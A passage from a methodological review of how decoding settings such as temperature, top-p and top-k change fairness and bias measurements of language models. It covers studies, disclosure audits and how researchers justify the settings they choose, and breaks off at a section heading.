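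The choice of model cannot fully explain the conflict, because both teams tested GPT-Neo 1.3B. In Das and Balke's tables, 38 of the 40 temperature correlations for that model are negative. Both teams also used the same type of prompt, included Black and White people, and measured sentiment with VADER.

Whether the negative words are at the peak of the distribution or in its tail doesn't resolve the conflict on its own either. GPT-Neo 1.3B gives the same next-word probabilities for a given prompt whoever runs it, so the negative words cannot be in the tail for one team and at the peak for the other. Their position can still explain why prompts or groups differ within a study, and one set of word counts supports this. When Dhamala and colleagues raised top-p from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words rose from 0.34% to 1.67% in texts about Christians but only from 2.26% to 2.63% in texts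 about atheists.

Truncation may explain part of the disagreement. With top-p fixed at 0.3, the model can sample only from the few most likely words, so a higher temperature just redistributes probability among them. But Das and Balke also saw negative text decrease with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 90, which allow many more words.

The length of the scored text and the cut-off seem more promising. At low temperatures, GPT-2-era models repeat themselves, so a long text can be a single negative phrase repeated. At higher temperatures, negative phrases are mixed with neutral ones. Suppose a text has five clauses. At a low temperature, all five are the same, and they are negative 20% of the time. At a high temperature, each clause is independently negative 25% of the time.

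| Scoring rule | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| First clause is negative | 20% | 25% |
| At least three of five clauses are negative | 20% | 10.4% |

Negativity rises with temperature when a team scores only the first clause, but falls by half when a team scores the whole text with a strict cut-off. Both are correct measurements of the same model. It is a conjecture that this happened in 2022, but it would be easy to test by taking a single set of 50-token texts, scoring both the first sentence and the full text, and applying both cut-offs.

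The share of negative texts can rise without the share of positive texts falling, because fewer texts are neutral. In the 2021 comparison, switching GPT-2 from greedy decoding to top-p sampling on the African American English prompts raised the negative share from 15% to 20%, but it also raised the positive share from 22% to 31%. A study that reported only negative sentiment would miss the rise in positive sentiment. Regard for White people in GPT-2's texts, by contrast, did become less favorable when Sheng and colleagues moved from top-k to top-p, with positive regard falling from 28% to 19% and negative regard rising.

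The studies also seem to disagree about top-k and beam search, but differences in study design explain more of this disagreement. Das and Balke found no consistent relation between top-k and negativity, but they only tested values up to *k* = 110, while Dhamala and colleagues tested values up to 2,000. Das and Balke also say that their high toxicity scores for beam search contradict the 2021 finding that beam search was the least biased method. But the 2021 metrics measured differences between groups, while Das and Balke measured the level of toxicity for each group. A method that produces equally toxic text about every group would do well on the 2021 metrics and badly on Das and Balke's.

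### Tests on chat models

Pandey and Chhetri (2026), whose test of Nepali social norms is described above, evaluated seven chat models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude-4-Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. They wrote about 2,400 sentence pairs, each with one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical sentence. In the main experiment they used different batches of pairs for different decoding settings, so the sentences changed along with the settings. In a smaller test, they avoided this problem by running the same 405 pairs at five temperatures and five values of top-p.

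The model rated its agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100, and a pair counted as biased if the stereotypical sentence got the higher rating. The share of biased pairs rose from 36% to 43% between temperatures 0 and 1, and from 36.4% to 41.4% between top-p 0.3 and 0.85. The average margin in favor of the stereotype also grew with temperature, from 25 to 27 points.

Randomness alone could produce this modest increase in measured bias. If the ratings were pure noise, the stereotypical sentence would win about half the time, so adding noise raises any rate below 50%. If sampling reversed one comparison in four, regardless of which sentence was ahead, the share of biased pairs would go from 36% to 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 64% = 43%, which is the published figure. This is another form of the 2021 diversity problem. Asking for each rating many times and comparing the averages would show whether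 the models' typical ratings had changed.

Pandey and Chhetri also gave the models the first six tokens of each stereotypical sentence and checked whether the continuation was closer to the stereotypical or the anti-stereotypical version. Temperature made almost no difference on this test. The share of stereotypical completions was 74.5% at temperature 0, 75.5% at 0.3, 74.4% at 0.7 and 74.0% at 1.0. They call this pattern U-shaped, but the values rise and then fall. With 405 pairs, the sampling error for a single model is about two points, which is larger than any of these changes.

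The metric is also doubtful. The published definition counts a completion as stereotypical only if its similarity to the stereotypical sentence exceeds 0.7. If 74% of completions passed that test, the average similarity would have to be at least 0.52, but the paper gives an average of about 0.22. The published rates must therefore come from some other rule. The prompts are the opening words of the stereotypical sentence, so they may also favor a match with it at every temperature.

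*FAIRGAMER* measures decisions instead of ratings. A model plays a video game character who offers a discount, divides resources among a team or chooses whether to raid an opponent. The researchers vary the class, race, age or nationality of the characters, average ten replies for each case, and compute

$$\text{FairMCV} = \frac{1}{1 + \log(1 + v)}$$

where *v* is the spread of the decisions across identities, divided by their average size. Identical treatment gives a score of 1, or 100%.

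The score's formula compresses differences, so DeepSeek-V3.2's improvement of at most about 5% at the higher temperature can reflect a reduction of up to about a quarter in unequal treatment. With a natural logarithm, the model's average score of 77.9% corresponds to a spread of 33% of the average decision, and a score 5% higher, 81.8%, corresponds to a spread of 25%.

Noise is unlikely to explain this improvement. Higher temperatures make an average of ten replies less stable, which by itself would increase the spread and lower the fairness score, but the score rose.

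Bias in generated code can be measured without a text classifier. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, asked four models to complete 343 short programs that make decisions about people, such as whether someone is suited to journalism. They ran each program on imaginary people who were identical except for one attribute. A program counted as biased if, for example, it accepted a man but rejected an otherwise identical transgender person. By this measure, up to 60.6% of a model's working programs were biased.

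This kind of test works well for comparing temperatures, as Rabbi and colleagues do, because the result comes from running the program and more varied wording cannot distort it. But the score covers only working programs, so if a higher temperature produces more broken ones, it also changes which programs are scored.

### Prompts and classifiers often matter more

An effect of a few percentage points is easier to interpret when compared with the effects of other choices. *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) compared prompts and decoding settings in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model was asked to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. There were four families of prompts, each with five paraphrases: a description of a job applicant, a story, an account of a workplace incident and an HR memo assessing a candidate.

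They ran every prompt five times at temperature 0.2 with top-p 0.9, and five times at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95, for a total of 3,200 texts. A text counted as stereotypical if it contained any of 12 words, including "submissive", "fanatical", "traditional" and "quiet".

Averaged over the four groups, 19% of the stories contained such a word, compared with about 2% of the HR memos. The overall rate rose only from about 7% at the lower settings to 8% at the higher ones. The change for individual groups ranged from −0.2 to +2.3 percentage points, which is within or close to sampling error for 400 texts per group and setting.

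These averages combine larger changes in opposite directions. The next table gives the percentage of stereotypical texts at the lower settings, then at the higher ones. Each percentage is based on 100 texts.

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 9 → 4 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 1 |
| Story | 16 → 26 | 17 → 29 | 14 → 23 | 10 → 17 |
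| Workplace incident | 5 → 3 | 18 → 8 | 1 → 2 | 7 → 5 |
| HR memo | 0 → 1 | 7 → 1 | 5 → 2 | 0 → 2 |

The higher settings increased stereotypical language in the stories by 7 to 12 points for all four groups. For Muslim men, they reduced it by 10 points in the incident reports and 6 in the HR memos. The overall change for Muslim men was only −0.2 points because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled. The increase in the stories is the most reliable of these results because it appears in every group. The 10-point fall could more easily be chance, since it is one of 16 comparisons, each with only 100 texts per setting.

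Changing only the decoding settings changed the result of an audit. Vladimirova and colleagues use an example rule that flags a model if any group's rate exceeds 5%. The model fails at both settings on stories and incident reports, but only at the lower settings on job descriptions and HR memos. Pooling the two settings hides this difference, and the model passes on the pooled HR memos with a highest rate of 4%. With so few texts near the threshold, a new random sample could also change the result.

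Temperature and top-p changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The word list may also exaggerate the difference between prompt families. The stories were longer, averaging about 130 words compared with about 100 for most of the other texts, and a story can use a word like "quiet" to describe an office without stereotyping anyone.

A smaller test in the same paper used a Mistral chat model. The prompt introduced Philippe and Elena, gave an irrelevant detail about each, and asked which one was the top manager. When Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe disliked travelling, the model named Elena in 50% of 50 answers and Philippe in 26% at the less random setting. At the more random setting, it named Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. Changing the wording and the order of the names had a larger effect. At the less random setting, Elena's share ranged from 0% to 100% across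 ten versions of the prompt, with five answers each.

*FAIRGAMER* shows a similar imbalance, in that changing the scenario moved DeepSeek-V3.2's score far more than changing the temperature did. The model scored between 80.7% and 82.1% when it offered discounts and between 63.1% and 68.4% when it competed for resources, a difference of 14 to 18 points depending on the type of identity.

The choice of classifier can also affect results more than decoding settings do. Akyürek and colleagues generated five GPT-3 texts per prompt at temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, with 10 and 30 new tokens, and scored them with two toxicity classifiers. On BOLD, the ratio of toxicity for women to toxicity for men was between 1.60 and 1.83 with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and between 0.83 and 0.85 with Perspective API. Measured toxicity was therefore higher for women with Detoxify and higher for men with Perspective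 API at every temperature and length tested.

On HONEST, however, both classifiers rated text about women as more toxic, and decoding had the larger effect. With 30 new tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the Detoxify ratio from 1.31 to 1.88, while the Perspective ratio rose only from 1.29 to 1.36. Regard, measured on the same texts, stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 for both prompt sets at every setting.

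## Undocumented settings: what fairness papers leave out

Readers can account for the effects of decoding only if they know which settings a study used, and fairness papers often omit some or all of them. In a 2022 study, Dhamala and colleagues briefly audited ten fairness papers and reported that three gave no decoding values and seven gave values without explaining why they were chosen. The audit is small and partly inconsistent, but several of its entries can be checked against the original papers, and larger audits in other fields have found similar gaps.

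A setting is undocumented if it affects the result and a reader cannot recover it from the paper, its appendix or its released code.

### Four grades of disclosure

| Grade | What the paper gives | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every setting that applies to the method | Top-p 0.9, temperature 1, top-k off, at most 20 tokens, 25 samples per prompt, seed 42 |
| Partial | Some of the settings | Top-p 0.9 |
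| By reference | The software or service whose defaults the researchers used | The library's default settings |
| None | Nothing about how the software chose the words | 25 samples per prompt |

A complete list depends on the method. Greedy decoding has no temperature to report, for example, while beam search has a beam width.

A paper can appear to report its decoding settings in full while omitting one that affects the results. In the five-word example from the first section, top-p 0.9 at temperature 1 gives "nurse" a probability of 42.1% and "cleaner" 10.5%. At temperature 0.5, the same top-p keeps only three words, "nurse" rises to 58.7%, and "cleaner" drops out. A paper that states only "top-p 0.9" could mean either. Omitting the sample count is even more serious for worst-of-*n* metrics, because the score depends directly on *n*.

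"Number of samples" can be ambiguous. To measure toxicity without a prompt, Gehman and colleagues generated a pool of 10,000 texts per model. They then drew *n* texts from the pool 1,000 times and averaged the highest toxicity score in each draw. They state both numbers, but if a paper gave only the size of the pool, readers could not interpret the score.

A reference to a default is useful only if readers can find out what the default was at the time. Dhamala and colleagues write that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, has a default top-p of 0.9. They link to the exact line of code in version 4.12.3, which is unusually precise. But that line is in an example script distributed with the library. A script can set a different default from the function it calls, so "Hugging Face's default settings" could mean either the script's defaults or the function's.

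Many papers document some settings more fully than others. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) used three hosted models to help select papers for a review. It reports the exact model versions and a temperature of 1.0, and states that the researchers did not configure any other settings. To recover top-p, a reader would have to know each service's default at the time.

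### When released code counts

Released code should count as disclosure if it contains the values that produced the results. It can be more precise than an appendix because it also shows the order in which the software applied temperature and top-p.

A link to a repository does not guarantee that the settings are in it. Researchers often enter settings on the command line, so the code may contain only defaults that they did not use. If the code leaves a setting unspecified, its value depends on the library version. The repository may also have been published for another purpose. Sheng and colleagues link to one in their 2019 paper, but mention it only as the place where they are publishing their annotations.

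Code is also a poor substitute for stating the settings in the paper, because someone comparing ten studies would have to search ten codebases for a handful of numbers. Lack of space is a weak excuse, even for short papers, since the main generation settings in Gehman and colleagues' appendix fit in a four-row table.

### The ten-paper audit

The audit covers papers from 2019 to 2021. Four of them appear in earlier sections: the 2019 template study, *RealToxicityPrompts*, *BOLD* and the 2021 survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation*. A fifth, *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation* (Yeo and Chen, 2020), measures gender bias in the jobs that models assign to men and women.

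The other five are mostly about controlling or reducing unwanted text. They are *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng et al., 2020), *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang et al., 2020), *DExperts* (Alisa Liu et al., 2021), *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (Ruibo Liu et al., 2021) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021).

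| Paper | Settings listed in the audit |
|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, 2019 | Unknown |
| Yeo and Chen, 2020 | Unknown |
| Gehman and colleagues, 2020 | Top-p of about 0.9 |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2020 | Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2020 | Temperature 1.0 |
| Alisa Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Top-p 0.9 |
| Ruibo Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Unknown |
| *BOLD*, 2021 | Top-p 0.95, top-k 40 |
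| Welbl and colleagues, 2021 | Top-p 0.9 |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2021 | Top-k 40 with temperature 0.7; top-p 0.95 |

Dhamala and colleagues write that the seven papers that reported values used fixed decoding settings "for which no motivation is stated". Reporting settings is a separate matter from giving a good reason for them.

The audit covers only temperature, top-k and top-p, not output length, number of samples or seed, so it cannot show whether a paper reported all of its settings or only some. A paper listed with one value might give every other setting in its appendix.

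### Comparing the entries with the papers

The main text of *RealToxicityPrompts* gives a top-p of 0.9, a limit of 20 tokens and 25 samples per prompt, and refers readers to the appendix, which adds a temperature of 1. The audit's entry is therefore correct but makes the paper look less transparent than it is. The appendix table lists no seed and no top-k value, so readers cannot tell whether top-k was off or at a default.

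The same appendix shows how full disclosure can expose an uneven comparison. One of the methods that Gehman and colleagues tested, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 as it generates text. PPLM took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2, so they drew only 10 texts per prompt instead of 25. They also ran PPLM on a larger version of GPT-2, with top-k 10 instead of top-p 0.9.

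Yet the caption of the main results table lists the scores as based on 25 texts, with no exception for PPLM. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM produced at least one toxic text for 17% of prompts, compared with 23% for the next-best method, which trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. But PPLM had fewer chances to produce a toxic text, with 10 samples per prompt instead of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, its rate would rise to 1 − 0.83^2.5, or about 37%, with 25 samples. The increase would be smaller if a few prompts accounted for most of the risk, so it is unclear whether PPLM was the better method. Readers can notice this problem only because the paper reports both sample counts.

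The "Unknown" entry for the 2019 template study is correct for the paper and its appendix. Sheng and colleagues report the number of samples and that they cut each text to at most one sentence, but not how they sampled the words. Their appendix documents the classifiers, including the number of passes over the training data. They describe the GPT-2 model they analysed as small in the text but medium-sized in the caption of their table of examples, so its size is not entirely clear.

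This omission affects their conclusion that an older Google language model is less biased overall than GPT-2. They do not say whether both models used the same decoding settings, so the difference could come partly from decoding.

Later experiments show how much the missing settings could matter. When Dhamala and colleagues changed only top-k on similar prompts, GPT-2's rate of negative regard for some groups varied by more than a factor of two. The 2019 paper may have used top-k 40 with temperature 0.7, as the 2020 and 2021 papers by Sheng's group did, but nothing in it confirms this.

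Yeo and Chen's paper has a similar gap. They gave GPT-2 and XLNet eight prompts such as "She works as" and "The man has a job as", generated 25 texts for each, and extracted the job from every text. They then scored each job by how closely its word embedding, a numerical representation of the word's meaning, aligned with a gender direction. Scores near zero are neutral, and higher scores mean the word is more strongly associated with women.

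| Prompts | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Female, average | 0.096 | 0.099 |
| Male, average | 0.009 | −0.005 |
| "The woman works as" | 0.093 | 0.183 |
| "She works as" | 0.083 | 0.043 |

The paper concludes that both models give men fairly neutral jobs and women female-associated ones. It does not state the decoding method, temperature, top-p, top-k, output length, seed or model sizes, and it does not link to code. The 25 samples per prompt imply random sampling, because greedy decoding would have produced the same text 25 times. For XLNet, replacing "The woman" with "She" cut the score by about three quarters. Each score is based on only 25 texts, so some of that difference may be chance. How much depends partly on the missing settings, because they affect how varied the generated jobs are.

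The omission is especially awkward because decoding is part of Yeo and Chen's own definition of fairness. They call a language generation system *C* fair if, for any two prompts *u* and *v*,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[b(C(u))] - \mathbb{E}[b(C(v))]\,\right| \le d(u,v)$$

where *b* is the bias score of a text and *d* is the distance between the prompts. Two similar prompts must therefore lead to similar average bias. *C* turns a prompt into a distribution over texts, which requires a model together with its decoding settings. The same model could satisfy the inequality at one temperature and violate it at another, so a verdict on "GPT-2" is incomplete without them.

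The entries for *BOLD* and the 2021 survey are also accurate but incomplete. The *BOLD* entry omits the repetition penalty of 1.2 used for CTRL. The survey compared four decoding methods, but its entry omits greedy decoding and beam search with a width of 16.

### How much the audit can support

Dhamala and colleagues do not explain how they chose the ten papers. Kai-Wei Chang, one of Dhamala's co-authors, also co-wrote four of the ten, *BOLD* and the three papers by Sheng and colleagues, which suggests that the group picked papers they knew instead of drawing a sample from the field. They marked one of Chang's papers "Unknown", which suggests that they recorded what was in print and not what the researchers remembered.

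Even if the ten papers were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 11% to 60%.

The audit also conflicts with the same paper's introduction, which cites Huang and colleagues, Yeo and Chen, and Alisa Liu and colleagues as examples of papers that omit decoding details. The audit marks Yeo and Chen's settings as unknown but lists values for the other two papers. It also marks the settings as unknown for the 2019 template study and Ruibo Liu and colleagues' paper, which are not among the introduction's examples.

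The introduction may count partial disclosure as an omission, but then it should also have cited Welbl and colleagues, whose audit entry likewise has only one value. The reference numbers may also have been mixed up. At least two papers lack these values, the 2019 study and Yeo and Chen's paper, and the total could be as high as five if every paper named in either place belongs on the list.

The introduction also says that fairness studies mostly report using the default settings of tools such as Hugging Face's library. The audit does not record whether a value was a default, so it does not count how many studies disclosed their settings by referring to a tool's defaults.

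Dhamala and colleagues recommend that fairness studies report their decoding details, but their own 2022 study is only partly documented by the four grades above. They list every value they tested and report generating 100 texts per prompt. They do not give a seed or the maximum generation length they used before cutting each text to one sentence. They also do not say which temperature they used when varying top-p and top-k, or whether top-k was off when they varied top-p.

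The audit stops in 2021, before most researchers had moved to chat models. The newer experiments in the previous section have stated temperatures, but they are a poor guide to ordinary practice because they were designed partly to test temperature.

### Reporting rates in other fields

Audits in other fields are much larger. Korn and colleagues examined 286 papers, published since 2022 at three leading software engineering conferences, that used language models to automate programming and related tasks. Of these, 200 (69.93%) gave at least one configuration parameter.

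This is close to the seven out of ten in the fairness audit, but the software engineering count also includes parameters that are not decoding settings, such as the input limit and the number of prompt iterations. Temperature came up 131 times, an output limit 33 times and top-p 29 times. If each mention came from a different paper, 46% gave a temperature and 10% gave a top-p value, so at most 10% gave both. Some papers may have had no top-p value to report, since top-p has no effect under greedy decoding.

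Of the 286 papers, 47 (16.43%) identified the exact version of the model. Korn and colleagues required a dated release or a similar identifier, so "GPT-3.5" did not count. Without the version, readers cannot be sure which model produced the results, even if the paper lists every decoding setting.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the broadest of these audits, covering evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It also summarises an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of those papers, 24 (15.1%) reported on the randomness of the model's answers, while 96.9% gave the model version. The gap between the 96.9% and the 16.43% in software engineering may be largely due to differences in what each team accepted as a version.

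Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers, 4,766 of which had full text available. Among the full-text papers, 524 tested models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Only 111 of them (21.2%) stated whether the mode was on. When the search covered only abstracts, the rate was 2.2% (23 of 1,044 papers). An audit can therefore miss most disclosures if it covers the wrong part of a paper, as the fairness audit missed the temperature in the appendix of *RealToxicityPrompts*.

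They also found that 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every item that applied to the model tested. The items include prompting strategy, tool use and reasoning mode. But they recorded temperature separately from the scored items and did not score top-p, output length or seed, so a paper could disclose every applicable item without giving any decoding settings.

| Field | Papers | What the papers disclosed | Share |
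|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 286 | At least one configuration parameter | 69.9% |
| Software engineering | 286 | Temperature | At most 45.8% |
| Software engineering | 286 | Top-p | At most 10.1% |
| Medicine | 159 | Randomness of the answers | 15.1% |
| Five applied fields | 524 | Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Five applied fields | 3,052 | Every scored item that applied, excluding decoding settings | 1.2% |

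These rates make it plausible that incomplete reporting is also common in fairness research, but we cannot use them to estimate how common, because reporting habits differ too much between fields. Which field reports more also depends on the item. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 28% of medical papers gave the date of the evaluation, compared with 6% of coding papers. However, 2.4% of coding papers disclosed every scored item, compared with 1.3% of medical papers and none of the 705 education papers.

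Many applied studies measure how often a model answers correctly, and one answer per question can seem sufficient. Fairness studies of text generation usually need many texts per prompt, which makes randomness harder to overlook. Both the 2019 template study and Yeo and Chen's paper give their sample counts but omit temperature and top-p. Fairness papers may therefore report the number of samples more often than medical papers report on randomness, yet be no better at reporting the other settings.

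The software engineering and medical audits covered only leading conferences and journals, whereas the fairness audit included work from less selective venues, such as a three-page workshop paper. This difference alone could make fairness papers look worse than papers in those fields.

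## Unjustified settings: defaults, copied values and reasons that would count

A paper can report every decoding setting and still leave readers unsure what its result means. In the two-group example above, reporting "temperature 0.7" would let another team repeat the measurement but would give no reason to prefer that result to the opposite one at 1.0. A setting is unjustified if the paper states it without explaining why it suits the claim. In the 2022 audit, none of the seven papers that gave any values explained this.

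One way to test a reason for a setting is to ask which other values it rules out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to decide on job, loan and university applications. They changed one detail at a time, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and looked for details that changed the decision but that the model did not cite in its reasoning. They used temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed 42 and a limit of 6,000 tokens, and explain that they sampled "to allow natural variation in model responses". This is a reason not to use greedy decoding, but it does not explain why they chose 0.7 rather than 0.5 or 1.

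The exact temperature matters because it can change the size of the effect. Suppose the decision were a single word, and at temperature 1 a model approved an application 50% of the time from a man and 54% of the time from a woman. At 0.7 the woman's rate would rise to 55.7%, so the gap would grow from 4 points to 5.7. For a stronger application, with approval rates of 90% and 91%, the gap would shrink from 1 point to 0.6. Arcuschin and colleagues report effects that average 3.4 points, but their models reason in text before deciding, so the influence of temperature is harder to predict than in this example. The researchers warn that such effects could alter tens of thousands of decisions once the models are in wide use. The best reason for choosing 0.7 to support that claim would be evidence that employers and lenders use it.

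### What "default" can mean

"We used the default settings" does not identify a single set of values. Dhamala and colleagues took their default top-p of 0.9 from an example script in Hugging Face's library. At the time, the library's generation function used greedy decoding by default. If a researcher turned on sampling and changed nothing else, it used temperature 1 and top-k 50, with top-p off.

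Many developers now publish a configuration file with their models, and the generation function reads its defaults from there. The file for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Vladimirova and colleagues tested, sets temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 and a repetition penalty of 1.05. Applied to the five-word example from the first section, these defaults give quite different results:

| Source of the default | Settings | "nurse" | "cleaner" |
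|---|---|---|---|
| Example script | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 42.1% | 10.5% |
| Generation function, nothing set | Greedy | 100% | 0 |
| Generation function, sampling on | Temperature 1, top-k 50 | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct file | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 52.4% | 0 |

A researcher who sets only the temperature for the Qwen model inherits the other three values from the file, perhaps without noticing. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, began to apply these files by default in early 2025, so upgrading it could change the sampling even if the researcher's own code stayed the same. Providers of commercial models set the defaults themselves and can change them from one model to the next.

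Even a precisely identified default is a weak reason for using a setting, because whoever chose it was probably not thinking about fairness. Dhamala and colleagues marked the usual defaults on their plots and concluded that they are "not always the best choice for fairness". GPT-Neo's regard for men and women, for example, was nearly equal at a top-p of 0.5. This is a good reason to consider 0.5 when deploying GPT-Neo, but a bad reason to use it when measuring the model's bias, because that would mean choosing the setting that makes the model look least biased.

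The best argument for using a default setting is that many people never change it, so the result describes a common use of the model. This argument needs evidence about which software people run.

### Matching a product or following its developer

A study that claims users of a product read worse text about some groups should use the product's settings. But outsiders often cannot see those settings, and one product may have several. In the Claude app, for instance, Anthropic lets users choose an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and marks one level as the default for each model. Anthropic's programming tool has its own default, which *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives as "xhigh", one step below the maximum. A company that builds a hiring tool on the same model may choose another setting.

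Matching therefore supports a claim about one product at one time. A claim about all its users requires knowing how many use each setting. If 80% keep a default with a gap of 4 points and 20% choose a setting with a gap of 9, the average gap is 5 points, and testing only the default would miss the users who see the 9-point gap.

The developer's recommendation is easier to find, and it supports a claim about how the model behaves when people use it as advised. But developers choose recommended settings for other purposes. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 discusses effort levels in terms of capability, speed and cost, none of which makes a level suitable for measuring bias. Following the guide would not lead to a single level, because it advises developers who use the model to try several on their own tests instead of reusing one they had tuned for an earlier model. A developer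 that knew which fairness tests its models would face could also recommend settings that do well on them.

### Greedy decoding and the appearance of stability

Researchers often choose greedy decoding because repeated runs should give the same answer, although some variation can remain. It suits a claim about which word has the highest probability at each step. It is a poor choice for showing that a model's behavior is stable, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found when measuring political bias.

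The researchers gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The test has 62 statements, each answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. For each condition, they drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. They calculated the average position directly from the model's probabilities for the four options, without sampling answers.

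The variation in the measured position *C* then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

where *s* is one combination of prompt details. The first part is randomness in the answers to a fixed prompt, and the second is the difference between prompts. Greedy decoding removes the first part but can increase the second.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a statement 60% of the time when the researcher words it one way and 40% of the time when the researcher words it another way. Counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0 gives these variances:

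| Temperature | Agreement, wording 1 | Agreement, wording 2 | Variance within a wording | Variance between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A researcher who uses only the first wording with greedy decoding gets the same answer every time and could conclude that the model firmly agrees. Using only the second wording could lead the researcher to conclude that it firmly disagrees.

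Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and found roughly this pattern in the four largest models. The total variation stayed about the same, but at low temperatures more of it came from the prompt. The shift was strong in the Qwen models and weak in the Gemma models, whose results changed little with temperature. Results on the Philippe and Elena test by Vladimirova and colleagues also depended strongly on wording at the less random setting. A fairness study that uses greedy decoding therefore needs many wordings per group, and ten templates may be too few.

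Debevc and colleagues chose temperature 1 for their main results, partly because it "maximizes the recoverable ideological signal", meaning the differences between the positions a model takes when told to adopt different political personas. This conflicts with their own finding that the signal was strongest at temperature 0 and fell steadily as the temperature rose. Total variation hardly changed, so the signal-to-noise ratio was also best at 0. Their other main reason, that temperature 1 does not exaggerate the effect of wording, is more convincing. Temperature 1 also suits a claim about the model's own distribution.

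They switched to the model's most likely answer, which greedy decoding would return, to test whether a model's answers to individual statements pointed in a consistent political direction and to compare versions of each model stored at different numerical precision. Lower precision can make the probabilities sharper or flatter, which would affect an average but usually leaves the top answer unchanged. The results differed by at most 0.05 between versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both settings have a reason tied to the question being asked, although part of the case for temperature 1 is weak.

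These findings come from multiple-choice answers. In open-ended text, a different first word can change everything that follows, so researchers cannot calculate the two kinds of variation from four probabilities and have to estimate them by sampling many texts for each of many wordings.

### Copied values and claims about mitigation

Copying an earlier study's settings makes sense when the claim is about change, for example that a new model has a smaller gap than GPT-2 had on the same test. But the same setting can have a different effect on another model. According to Anthropic's migration guide, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can turn the same text into up to 35% more tokens than the previous one, so a limit of 50 tokens might hold only as much text as 37 tokens did before. The effect of temperature also varies, and the same change affected the Qwen models much more than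 the Gemma models.

Copying a setting also does not justify it if the original study gave no reason for it. If ten papers use top-p 0.9 because the first one did, their agreement is no evidence that 0.9 is a good choice. A team that wants continuity with earlier work can run both the old settings and settings that suit its own claim, which takes twice the compute.

A study of a mitigation, a method for reducing bias, needs a different justification for its settings. It should at least use the same settings with and without the mitigation, because otherwise the settings could account for the improvement. It should also show that the mitigation reduces bias more than a simple change of settings does. Raising top-p alone more than halved GPT-Neo's gap between Christians and atheists, so a mitigation that halves a gap at one setting may offer little that adjusting top-p would not.

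In a fair test, researchers would put equal effort into tuning the decoding settings for the original and modified models, require similar text quality from both, and compare the levels as well as the gap. They should choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure the result on another. Otherwise, they will partly be selecting settings that did well by chance.

### Sweeps and worst cases

Researchers who sweep a range of settings don't have to defend a single value. If one group fares worse at every reasonable setting, they can claim that the direction of the gap does not depend on decoding, which results from a single setting cannot show.

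The main objection to testing many settings is the number of texts required. Dhamala and colleagues tested 25 settings by varying top-p, temperature and top-k separately. With 110 template prompts and 100 texts per prompt, that comes to 275,000 texts per model. Testing every combination of their values would take 540 settings and 5.94 million texts.

Debevc and colleagues faced the same problem with prompts, where their factors allowed 134,400 combinations. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which picks a small set of combinations so that each value of each factor appears about equally often. In a set of 300, each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times. The same method would work for decoding settings. It shows the average effect of each factor with few runs, but it can miss cases where one factor changes the effect of another. This limitation matters for fairness studies because Akyürek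 and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depended on output length.

The range of values tested also needs a reason. Dhamala and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9, and Debevc and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 2, so "robust to temperature" could mean quite different things in two such studies. Averaging over a range adds the assumption that every setting in it matters equally.

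Reporting the worst case, the largest gap in the sweep, suits an audit meant to check whether a gap could exceed some limit. But the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose the true gap is 5 points at all 25 settings and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, which is about right for 1,000 texts per group when a quarter of them are negative. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will average about 8.9 points. Generating new texts at the worst setting and measuring the gap again would remove this bias. The worst case can also come from a setting that nobody uses, so an audit should cover only the settings that users or companies can choose.

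### When the provider fixes the sampling

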